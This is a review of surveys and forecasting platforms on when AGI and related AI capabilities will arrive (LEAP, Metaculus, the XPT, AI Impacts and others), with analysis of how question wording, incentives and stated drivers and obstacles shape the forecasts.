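The benefit of asking the same people again first became clear in 2026. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Individually, 15% of people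 moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Surveying a different sample each time could have shown the rise in the averages, but not how many people changed their ratings in each direction.

Panellists can also see the published results of earlier surveys, so by the second year their opinions are no longer independent. The design therefore has some of the feedback and pressure to conform found in a Delphi study.

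### Three scenarios and the 23%

LEAP's first survey set out three scenarios for the end of 2030. Each describes what AI can do at no more than the cost of a human professional, not how widely people use it.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take an expert 8 hours | Does almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
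| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely has new ideas that work | Helps laboratories make rapid, incremental advances | Compresses years of research into months or less |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Publishable novels, with normal editing | Prizewinning novels, and it negotiates the film rights |
| Home robots | Load a dishwasher slowly, with occasional help | Do so as fast as most people, in any American home | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

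The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match when surveyed in December 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, leaving about half for the moderate one. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the chance experts gave the rapid scenario, rather than the share of panellists they expected to choose it.

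The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% probability. One panellist might be certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose it and that most will choose something else. Another might think there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody chooses it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both can reasonably answer 23%, though the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. The blogger titotal explained in detail the mistake of treating the share as a probability and raised it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which then corrected both the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

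A commenter on titotal's post raised another objection, which rewording the result can't fix. The slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers, which Metaculus users didn't expect in a reliable, general form until 2032. Calling this "slow" may have led panellists to expect more progress than they would have without the example. The instructions tell panellists to pick the closest overall match, so someone who expected no progress could still choose the slow scenario. The 28% therefore can't be read as support for dishwashing robots by 2030.

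Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, makes a similar complaint about a different survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), arguing that the institute's blog summary lost the nuance of the full report. It's worth reading the wording of a LEAP question before quoting the number.

### The panel's date for AGI

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked directly about AGI. To qualify, a system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

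This standard is easier to meet than HLMI in two respects, since the machine needs no physical skills and may cost more than a person. It's harder in that a system only slightly better than the average lawyer would fail, because one lawyer in ten is much better than average. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the standard differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which would be harder still.

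Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it would. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

The year 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To put it back, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

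- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises in a straight line. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers and may not match any single panellist's view. But it's closer than 2050 to what most readers will understand by "the year experts expect AGI". In its heading for this result, the institute gives 2050 as the median date and states the condition only in the text below.

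Forecasters are also predicting when the panel will agree that a qualifying system exists, not when the system will first appear. If one appeared in 2045 and the experts argued about it for five years before agreeing, the correct answer would be 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey asked experts to forecast risks under the earlier slow and rapid scenarios, and didn't ask for a new AGI date. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The institute planned to ask about AI's benefits next.

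### Metaculus's two questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and users can change their forecasts at any time. The site's easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), one unified system, rather than four separate programs joined together, has to pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), do well on a set of language puzzles called the Winograd Challenge, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* without excessive training.

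Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, omits the word "weakly". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send pictures and sound as well as text. It must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

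| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecast dates for general AI and weakly general AI both moved much earlier between 2021 and early 2025. Since then, the date for general AI has barely changed, so the expected wait has shrunk by about a year. The date for weakly general AI moved later by sixteen months between August 2025 and July 2026, while AI progressed rapidly on most measures.

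This doesn't have to mean that forecasters became more pessimistic. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance that it would happen by 5 June 2030. When January passed without a qualifying system, that first 25% was gone. The remaining 75% has its midpoint where the old curve had reached

25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%

A forecaster who learned nothing in those months except that the event hadn't happened could have moved her median from April 2027 to about November 2028, assuming a straight line between the old median and the 75% point of June 2030. The site's users moved theirs by about as much, to the slightly earlier date of August 2028.

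The rules may also cause some delay. The question requires a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a company with a capable model must also choose to test it on an old video game and in a Turing test. Precise criteria settle arguments about whether the event has happened, but the date when a system passes particular tests can differ from the date when it gains the ability those tests were chosen to measure.

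### A survey without scoring

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed experts in autumn 2023. Of the 328 who took part, 231 answered the questions about AGI. Asked whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, 45% said it was very or somewhat likely, 49% said it was very or somewhat unlikely, and 6% didn't know.

The figure of about 45% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If 45% of them thought the chance was 60% and the rest thought it was 5%, the average would be about 30%. If the rest thought it was 45%, the average would be about 52%, but respondents would have ticked the same boxes in both cases.

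The center offered no reward for accuracy and didn't ask for written reasons on these questions. The event it asked about resembles LEAP's, since both depend on experts agreeing that AGI exists. LEAP's figures imply a roughly 20% chance by 2039, which Elon's respondents would have called unlikely. The two results are compatible if a large minority of experts are optimistic, but Elon's categories are too broad to check this.

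### Why the dates differ in the same year

The forecasts available by 2022 covered different milestones and spanned 136 years. Metaculus had a median of 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave 2046 for advanced AI, and its superforecasters gave 2060. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2164 for full automation of labour.

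The effect of definitions is easiest to see on Metaculus, because it used the same method for both questions. Making the tests harder moved the forecast date by twelve years, though the two questions may have attracted somewhat different users.

The XPT shows how much the choice of forecasters matters. Superforecasters and experts answered the same question under the same rules, and their median dates were fourteen years apart. The difference between the XPT and Metaculus also seems to come mostly from who answered or how. Their harder tests overlapped heavily, and the XPT's version didn't require a robot, so its forecasts should have been earlier. Instead, the XPT experts' date was six years later than Metaculus's, and the superforecasters' date was twenty years later.

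People who choose to forecast AI on an open website may expect faster progress than others do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a comparable group, respondents to an open AI survey, as fairly junior, with fairly short timelines. A small market on Manifold, another forecasting site, adds weak support. *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria and has shown an expected date of 2036, about four years later than Metaculus's recent medians. But Manifold's figure is a mean, which a few very late dates can make much later.

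AI Impacts randomly varied the form of its questions and found that this also changed the forecasts. No tournament or panel has tested its own AGI question this way, so nobody knows how much LEAP's date depends on asking first for the probability of AGI before 2100 and then for a year.

LEAP's dates are later than those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024, who put HLMI at 2042. Definitions can't explain the gap, because HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, and so on the whole ought to come later. The mix of professions isn't an obvious explanation either. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts differed significantly in only 8% of comparisons, about what chance would produce. The remaining possible explanations are the longer time LEAP's panellists spend on each answer, the need for a majority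 to agree, the high threshold set by the 90th percentile, and differences between people who accept a yearlong commitment and those who fill in one questionnaire.

Superforecasters have also moved closer to experts since 2022. In LEAP's first three surveys, they were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the forecasts about AI progress and expected less progress on 26%. By 2026, they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2047, after adjusting for the question's condition. The XPT's superforecasters had given about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The two define AGI differently, but LEAP's definition is hardly easier to meet.

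### Whether rewards work for distant events

Paying forecasters for accuracy gives them only a weak incentive when the event is decades away. Suppose a panel pays 100 dollars multiplied by one minus the Brier score on a question that resolves in 2060. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% but writes 50% to sound more impressive adds (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 to her expected score, which lowers her expected payment by one dollar. Discounted at 5% a year from 2026, that dollar is worth 19 cents today. If the question resolved in 2100, she would probably not live to collect the payment.

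Larger prizes are not a simple fix. Murphy and colleagues point out that big rewards for the top few forecasters encourage extreme answers, because cautious forecasts rarely win.

The XPT provides a small test of whether rewards and teamwork affect forecasts. The institute asked whether global output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, once in the tournament and again in the follow-up survey without rewards. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, so rewards and teamwork made almost no difference to it. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only 10 experts answered in the tournament, compared with 58 in the survey, so their result is too uncertain to interpret.

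The follow-up survey, which offered no rewards, also produced inconsistent answers. It asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined by the same 15% growth. The medians were 3.8% for superforecasters and 16% for experts, both higher than their answers for that much growth by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some people must have contradicted themselves, probably because the words "transformative AI" brought different things to mind. It is unknown whether rewards would have made them notice, because the tournament didn't ask both questions.

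One alternative is to score forecasters against each other. In the simplest version, a panellist earns more the closer she comes to her colleagues' forecasts, so the organisers can pay her immediately. But if she believes the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% and expects everyone else to say 40%, she earns the most by answering 40%. More elaborate schemes are meant to reward honest answers the most, and the institute was still comparing them when LEAP began. All these schemes depend on what other people answer, so none can penalise an error that the whole panel shares.

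LEAP's other approach is to score forecasters on questions that resolve within a few years, then see what the most accurate ones think about the distant future. This rewards careful work now, and it would be useful to know whether the best short-run forecasters consistently expected AGI earlier or later than the rest. But the best forecasters in a group may still not be good enough. Both groups in the XPT underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025, so a forecaster could have finished near the top and still have predicted much slower progress than occurred.

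## Drivers and obstacles that respondents name

People can check the reasons behind a forecast for 2060 long before they can score the forecast itself. For example, someone who expects electricity shortages to slow AI could turn out to be wrong about the shortages within a few years.

Surveys collect reasons in three main ways. Some give respondents a list to tick. Because everyone considers the same options, researchers can count the answers and compare groups, but they miss any reason left off the list. Others ask a "what if" question, such as how much slower progress would have been with half the money. The answers show how important respondents think each factor is, provided they can judge how events would have gone otherwise. Others ask for free-text answers, which let respondents raise any reason and explain how one factor leads to another. But if an expert doesn't mention electricity,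 researchers can't tell whether the expert thinks it unimportant or didn't think of it.

### A list of research approaches

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents could tick any number of options from a list of 17, and ticked between four and five on average.

| Option | Share who ticked it |
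|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a complete mind) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from computer models of the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI with a body) | 34.9% |
| Methods that are completely unknown today | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain) | 29.0% |
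| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Other methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence (many simple agents acting together) | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets (networks of linked probabilities) | 2.6% |

The three most popular options all involve understanding how minds or brains work. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets came fourth to sixth, each ticked by fewer than two in five respondents. These approaches dominated the decade after the survey, which ran in 2012 and 2013, and their combination is behind today's language models. The respondents may still be right about HLMI, which could need more than these three.

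The list respondents chose from has no options for money, energy or law, so the answers give little information about obstacles. The option closest to an obstacle is "completely unknown" methods. About a third of respondents thought such methods might be among the biggest contributors, which suggests they saw existing methods as insufficient.

About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". To be consistent, they should also have said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%, but only two people in the whole survey did. Many of them may have read the option as meaning that no single method would be enough.

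The four groups of experts gave similar answers, except on whole brain emulation. None of the most cited authors selected it, while 46% of the people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) did.

### Imagining half as much of each input

AI Impacts asked a "what if" question about the past. In its 2023 survey, respondents imagined that only half as much of one input had been available over the previous decade, and estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. There were five inputs:

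- researcher effort
- the decline in the cost of computation
- effort put into increasing the size and availability of training datasets
- funding
- progress in AI algorithms

Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. They generally considered all five inputs substantial, but disagreed widely about each one. Grace and colleagues chart the estimates without listing the figures.

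The ranking is less informative than it looks because the question about computing worked differently from the others. Respondents imagined that the cost of computing had fallen about half as far "on a log scale", not that there was half as much computing. If the cost really fell to a sixteenth of its starting level, half as far on a log scale is a fall to a quarter, because 4 × 4 = 16. By the end of the decade, the same budget would then have bought only a quarter as much computing as it really did. Respondents may have put computing first partly because they were asked to imagine a larger cut to it than to the other inputs. The team kept this wording so that results could be compared with its earlier surveys, but it makes the inputs harder to compare with one another.

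The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers and computers, and the question doesn't specify whether halving the funding halves those too. A respondent who assumed it did would give a much higher figure than one who assumed the staff and machines stayed the same.

Algorithms and computing are also hard to separate because some algorithmic advances depend on large amounts of computing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes these from advances that help models of any size. Layer normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a manageable range, helps at any size. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common in current models. If most of the important advances depended on large amounts of computing, halving the growth in computing would have removed much of the algorithmic progress as well.

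Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% for funding means that half the money would have produced no progress in ten years, which is hard to believe.

In a survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than computing as important to the success of their projects, and more said that talent limited which projects they took on. A shortage of data was also a more common reason for rejecting a project than a shortage of computing. These results appear to contradict the high ranking of computing, but the respondents were describing their own work. Researchers with modest projects may need skilled colleagues more than additional chips, even if the field's most capable systems depend on large numbers of chips.

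Most respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues predicted that unlimited computing power would speed up progress by at least 50%. The other two surveys don't show how more computing power would affect future progress.

### Reasons in the experts' own words

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has the largest collection of written reasons. In its first three surveys, experts, superforecasters and members of the public wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words.

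Experts who considered rapid progress likely often argued that larger models, more data and more computing had steadily produced more capable systems and would continue to do so. One cited results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which suggested that the length of task AI could complete was growing four- to tenfold each year. At that rate, systems would be completing tasks that take weeks or months by the late 2020s. Many also expected AI to take over part of AI research, so that each improvement would help to produce the next. Some thought companies could get much better results in mathematics from existing models by giving them more computing time for each answer.

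Respondents cited investment as both a cause and a sign of progress. Some argued that competing companies had already announced building plans so large that electricity use would rise very sharply, and that rivalry between the United States and China would add to the pressure.

Experts who expected slow progress gave more varied reasons. Some thought that even the moderate scenario for 2030 required a big change in the underlying technology, and that such a change was unlikely to come soon. Bergal's *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* covers the same argument, that current machine learning techniques are insufficient. Others expected shortages of good training data or of electricity. One wrote, "I expect energy to be the chief bottleneck to AI progress".

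Another group thought that the world outside the laboratory would be slow to change, as some of the Millennium Project's panellists had in 2007. One expert argued that major systems take longer than four or five years to transform, and that each field has barriers that outsiders don't see. Another said these barriers might become more important as AI improves, because once AI makes most steps of a process fast, the remaining slow step determines how long the whole process takes. Similarly, a bottleneck in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does today if world shipping suddenly increased.

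Suppose a project consists of 80 days of analysis and 20 days of physical testing. If AI does the analysis a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days instead of 100. Making the AI another hundred times faster would save less than one more day.

Some respondents drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another thought the progress of the last three years was immense and expected highly autonomous systems within the next five.

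Murphy and colleagues analysed the explanations question by question, comparing what people with high and low forecasts had written. The team mostly describes how common an argument was with words such as "many" and "commonly", so readers can't tell whether 20 experts or 120 were worried about energy. Human judges and language models also scored the explanations to award prizes for quality. The team keeps the scoring criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. The prizes encourage careful explanations, but they may also encourage people to give their most impressive argument instead of the one that persuaded them.

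AI Impacts counted the written answers to one question, which asked respondents in 2023 which occupations they expected to be among the last that machines could do. It sorted the answers into the categories of O*NET, a database of occupations. The most common were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). AI researchers therefore named their own kind of work most often, ahead of any physical trade. This fits a LEAP panellist's remark that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it", since AI researchers know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs.

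### Obstacles to building AI and obstacles to using it

Some of these obstacles could prevent engineers from building a capable system, others could keep people from using one that already exists, and a few could do both.

| Obstacle | Effect on building a capable system | Effect on wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that are fundamentally inadequate | Could prevent it | Nothing to adopt until somebody solves the problem |
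| Shortage of training data | Could delay it | Small, once the system works |
| Shortage of electricity or chips | Could limit the largest training runs | Could make the system too expensive for most users |
| Local differences, such as road layouts | Could make a general system harder to build | Slows expansion from one place to the next |
| Trials and approval by regulators | Usually small | Can add years |
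| Professional habits and a preference for people | Almost none | Could limit use permanently |

Müller and Bostrom's list and AI Impacts' "what if" questions cover only factors that affect AI's abilities. The explanations in LEAP also cover factors that affect AI's adoption, partly because LEAP's questions do. LEAP had separate questions about the cognitive limitations of AI systems and about barriers to their adoption, but the answer to its question about AI's impact on society depends on both ability and adoption.

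Panellists sometimes cited slow adoption when forecasting what AI will be able to do. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 describe AI's abilities, which don't depend on whether a hospital is willing to buy a system. Yet Murphy and colleagues use the argument that major systems change slowly to explain why experts expected less progress than the leaders of AI companies, whose claims were mostly about ability. Anyone who read "progress" as change in the world would have expected the rapid scenario later.

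The same confusion may partly explain why researchers expect full automation of labour (FAOL) so much later than HLMI, since a question about surgeons and shop assistants can easily bring to mind hospitals, customers and laws. No AI Impacts survey asked respondents for written reasons alongside both dates, so this explanation is untested.

There is better evidence that people answering the FAOL question were thinking of one very difficult job. Among people asked fixed-probability questions, the date for the last occupation was about 32 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and the date for FAOL was about 38 years earlier. The date for surgeons was only 6 years earlier, and the date for truck drivers hardly changed. These are differences between trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The estimates for the last occupation and FAOL are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals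 of roughly 5 to 59 and 13 to 62 years. But if people dated FAOL by imagining the hardest job, the two dates should shift by similar amounts, as they did.

### Which obstacles have begun to bind

A lack of money was not yet seriously slowing progress in AI as a whole in 2025. The economist Jason Furman, whom Murphy and colleagues cite, estimated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of the year. He attributed about half of economic growth to the AI boom, after allowing for what would have happened without it.

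A narrower series from Our World in Data put global private investment in AI at 130 billion dollars in 2024, and the median LEAP expert expected it to double by 2030. This series probably leaves out companies' internal research and data centres, so it's a poor measure of their spending on computing.

Forecasters had underestimated this spending before. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, that forecast was already wrong when a comparable one for 2025 could not yet be judged. The 2024 forecast must have been too low, because the highest cost so far can only rise. The estimated amount of computing a dollar buys was also already outside the forecasters' 90% range.

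Funding could still become an obstacle if investors lose confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's panellists disagreed about this risk in a later survey. Some saw high company valuations and the rapid construction of data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify them.

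Inadequate methods and a shortage of data had not stopped progress on software tasks by May 2026. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take humans. The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. That was more than four fifths of the expected rise, in under three weeks. However, the result comes from one model, and software tasks avoid most obstacles involving physical work or regulation.

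It is harder to judge whether electricity is an obstacle. AI used about 1% of American electricity, according to the baseline given to LEAP's panellists in 2025. The median expert expected 7% by 2030, and three quarters expected at least 5%. Most experts therefore expected the industry to find several times as much power, regardless of what they wrote about bottlenecks. But growing use doesn't prove that supply is adequate. If AI companies wanted 10% of the country's electricity and could get only 7%, their use would still have risen sevenfold. Long waits for a grid connection, or finished chips sitting unused for lack of power, would be better evidence of a shortage. For memory chips, too, prices and delivery times would be better evidence than rising sales.

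Companies also have ways around a shortage. Some panellists expected them to build data centres outside the United States, where power and permits might be easier to get. Better software can help too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this using "effective compute":

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is how many times as much computing the old software would need to reach the same ability. If new software makes training three times as efficient and a company doubles its computing, its effective compute rises sixfold. If a power shortage prevented the doubling, the company would still have a threefold gain. Epoch AI warns that this is a simplification, because it assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. The threefold estimate would also be too optimistic if the software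 improvements depended on experiments with more computing.

Regulation already slows the arrival of AI-discovered drugs. One LEAP panellist said the median time to win American approval was over ten years, and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have begun Phase III trials, the last stage before approval. Even an excellent drug designed by AI in 2025 would probably not reach patients by 2027. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040.

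For self-driving taxis, it isn't clear that local barriers are binding. They provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and one expert observed that Waymo, the leading operator, was more than doubling its business every year. Six doublings would bring the share to

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17%

by the end of 2030, close to the median expert's forecast of 20%. The median superforecaster expected only 8%, which is about five doublings. Low forecasters argued that companies have to adapt the technology to each region, sometimes to individual junctions, so success in Phoenix doesn't carry over to Boston. If they are right, growth should slow as operators run out of easy cities.

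### Whether reasons predict dates

Müller and Bostrom checked whether people who named different drivers also gave different dates, as they should if reasons determine forecasts. They had wondered, for example, whether people who considered embodied systems crucial would expect HLMI later, but found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the years they gave. With 170 responses and some dates centuries away, the survey could easily have missed a modest relationship, but its result makes a strong one unlikely.

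The XPT allows a more demanding test because its participants also forecast several of the drivers. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* put their figures for spending growth and algorithmic progress into Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI will arrive. With the superforecasters' figures, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked directly. For experts, the model gave 65% and the direct answer was 16%. Ajeya Cotra's model, with the superforecasters' inputs, gave 35% by 2070, also far above their direct answer.

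The forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent, because they could reasonably reject both models. For instance, they might have thought that more computing and better algorithms would not be enough. The models also estimate when developers could train a sufficiently capable system, while the direct question defined transformative AI by extremely fast economic growth, which requires widespread use. Slow adoption could therefore explain part of the difference. But the forecasters' expectations for computing and algorithms clearly weren't the main reason for their low probabilities.

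LEAP's comparison of high and low forecasters can't settle whether people's reasons predict their forecasts, because it grouped people by forecast before looking at their reasons. A better test would have someone classify the explanations without seeing the forecasts, then check whether the classifications predict the dates. LEAP has the data for this test, because its eighth survey asked the same people which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040 and when they expected AGI to arrive.

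## Other surveys about AI that people carry or wear

Apart from the Millennium Project's 2007 study, few surveys have covered portable AI by name. Most cover one part of it, such as phones that understand speech, glasses connected to the internet or daily conversations with a chatbot. Readers can't combine these results into a forecast for portable AI as a whole, because a person can expect everyone to own a smartphone without expecting the phone to whisper the name of a passing acquaintance. But the results give some idea of which parts experts found plausible, and by when.

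### Phones and spoken assistants

Shortly after the Millennium Project's study, Elon University and the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, asked people to judge eight scenarios for 2020. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008) reports answers from 1,196 people, 578 of whom the organisers counted as experts. The respondents volunteered, so they weren't a random sample. They could only "mostly agree" or "mostly disagree" with each scenario.

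Among the experts, 77% mostly agreed that the mobile phone would be the main internet connection in 2020, and the only one for a majority of the world's people. This would have been a large change, because at most 15% of the roughly 4 billion mobile phones at the end of 2008 could go online, according to MediaPost's *Pew*, a news report on the survey.

Two other scenarios were closer to portable AI. One was that talking to computers and controlling them by touch would be common; 64% of the experts mostly agreed, 21% mostly disagreed and the rest didn't answer. The other covered virtual worlds and augmented reality, which lays digital information over a person's view of the world; 55% mostly agreed and 30% mostly disagreed. As in Elon's later question about AGI, these figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities.

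Like the Millennium Project's statements, the scenarios bundled several predictions, so the 64% covers more than speech. In the same scenario, people commonly typed in the air on a projected keyboard that only they could see.

Some written answers were much more like the 2007 scenario. Jim Kohlenberger, who directed a coalition of internet telephone companies, imagined badges with voice recognition that would act as personal assistants and give directions. The journalist Josh Quittner expected people to carry a screen for reading and to talk through a tiny earplug. Elon University published these among the most provocative answers and warned that they didn't represent majority views.

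Two years later, the idea of an intelligent assistant was not prominent in the phone industry. Rudy De Waele's "m2020" exercise collected lists of five important mobile trends for the coming decade from 37 industry analysts. Wood (2010), in *Mobiles manifesting AI*, believed that he was the only one of the 37 to mention either "AI" or "personal digital assistant". A few others came close, including one who expected "smart agents" that would work out a user's situation from their location and habits. Each analyst could list only five trends and must have left out many they considered likely, so the omissions are weak evidence that they doubted such assistants would arrive.

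In 2018, Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassed experts about AI and life in 2030. Perry Hewitt, a marketing executive, wrote that 16% of Americans had a smart speaker but that these were "relatively dumb devices". She hoped for an assistant that would learn that the school bus due at 7:10 really comes at 7:16. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist, expected people to converse directly with AI and to have access to everything they had learned. Another respondent thought personal logs would record a large part of people's memory. Like the Millennium Project's scenario for 2030, these answers describe conversation with AI and stored memories, but they include no probabilities or count of how many experts agreed.

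### Glasses, clothes and implants

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) has the most specific forecasts for things that people wear. In March 2015, the Forum asked when each of 21 technologies would reach a "tipping point", and received 816 responses. *Deep Shift* describes the respondents as executives and experts from the information and communications industry. The Forum's *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015) also lists young people and academics among them, so the sample may have been less specialised than the word "experts" suggests.

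Respondents chose a range of years or "never". The table gives the results for four things people carry, wear or have implanted, and for online storage, which *Deep Shift* describes as a way to extend personal memory.

| Tipping point | Average year | Expected it by 2025 | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 2022 | 91.2% | 2.1% |
| 10% of reading glasses are connected to the internet | 2023 | 85.5% | 6.1% |
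| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 2023 | 81.7% | 8.9% |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | 2023 | 80.7% | 6.4% |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 2018 | 91.0% | 8.2% |

In a press release, the World Economic Forum (2015) described the tipping points as the times when technologies become mainstream. This fits 90% of people using smartphones, but a single company could meet the condition for implantable phones by selling just one. The three items dated 2023 therefore describe very different amounts of change.

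The average years also leave out everyone who answered "never". The Forum considered counting "never" as a number such as 50 years, but thought this less sound. Doing so would have moved the average for the implantable phone from 2023 to about 2027, and for connected clothes only from 2022 to about 2023. The averages are therefore least reliable for the technologies with the most "never" answers.

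What counts as clothes is also unclear. *Deep Shift* supports this item mainly with evidence about watches. It quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that annual sales of smartwatches and other bands would rise from around 70 million in 2015 to 514 million within five years, or about one for every fifteen people on Earth. A respondent who counted watches could easily expect 10% of people to be wearing something connected by 2025, but there was much less reason to expect this of shirts.

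None of the five items requires any intelligence. Glasses that only displayed emails would count. The survey is good evidence that people in the industry expected connected devices to spread quickly, but it provides little information about what they expected the devices to do.

### When a device works and when people can buy it

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. The survey asks for two dates for each technology. In NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), which had 2,900 respondents, the first date is for "technological realisation", when the technology works somewhere in the world, and the second is for "social realisation", when it becomes "applicable/widely used in Japan".

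Asking separately about invention and adoption suits portable AI, because the two may be many years apart. If a panel gave 2028 for a working earpiece and 2045 for common use, it would expect most of the delay to come after the invention. The Millennium Project asked for only one likelihood, so a panellist who answered 30% may have doubted either that engineers could build the device or that most people would carry it.

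NISTEP's second date, for social realisation, is still too early to use as a forecast of when most people will have the technology. The survey defines social realisation in a way that requires only that the technology be available as goods and services, not that it be widely used. An expensive device that a few hundred enthusiasts had bought would meet that definition. A forecast of portable AI needs a third date, for when a stated share of the population carries the device.

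NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) covers 702 topics. Its lists of the most important and most competitive topics in each field contain no general-purpose assistant, translation device or memory aid, but two of the topics are related to portable AI:

- Wearable devices that monitor the inside of the body: technically possible in 2028 and in use in 2031.
- Robotic equipment that supports the thinking and movement of elderly and mildly disabled people, so that they can live independently: technically possible in 2028 and in use in 2030.

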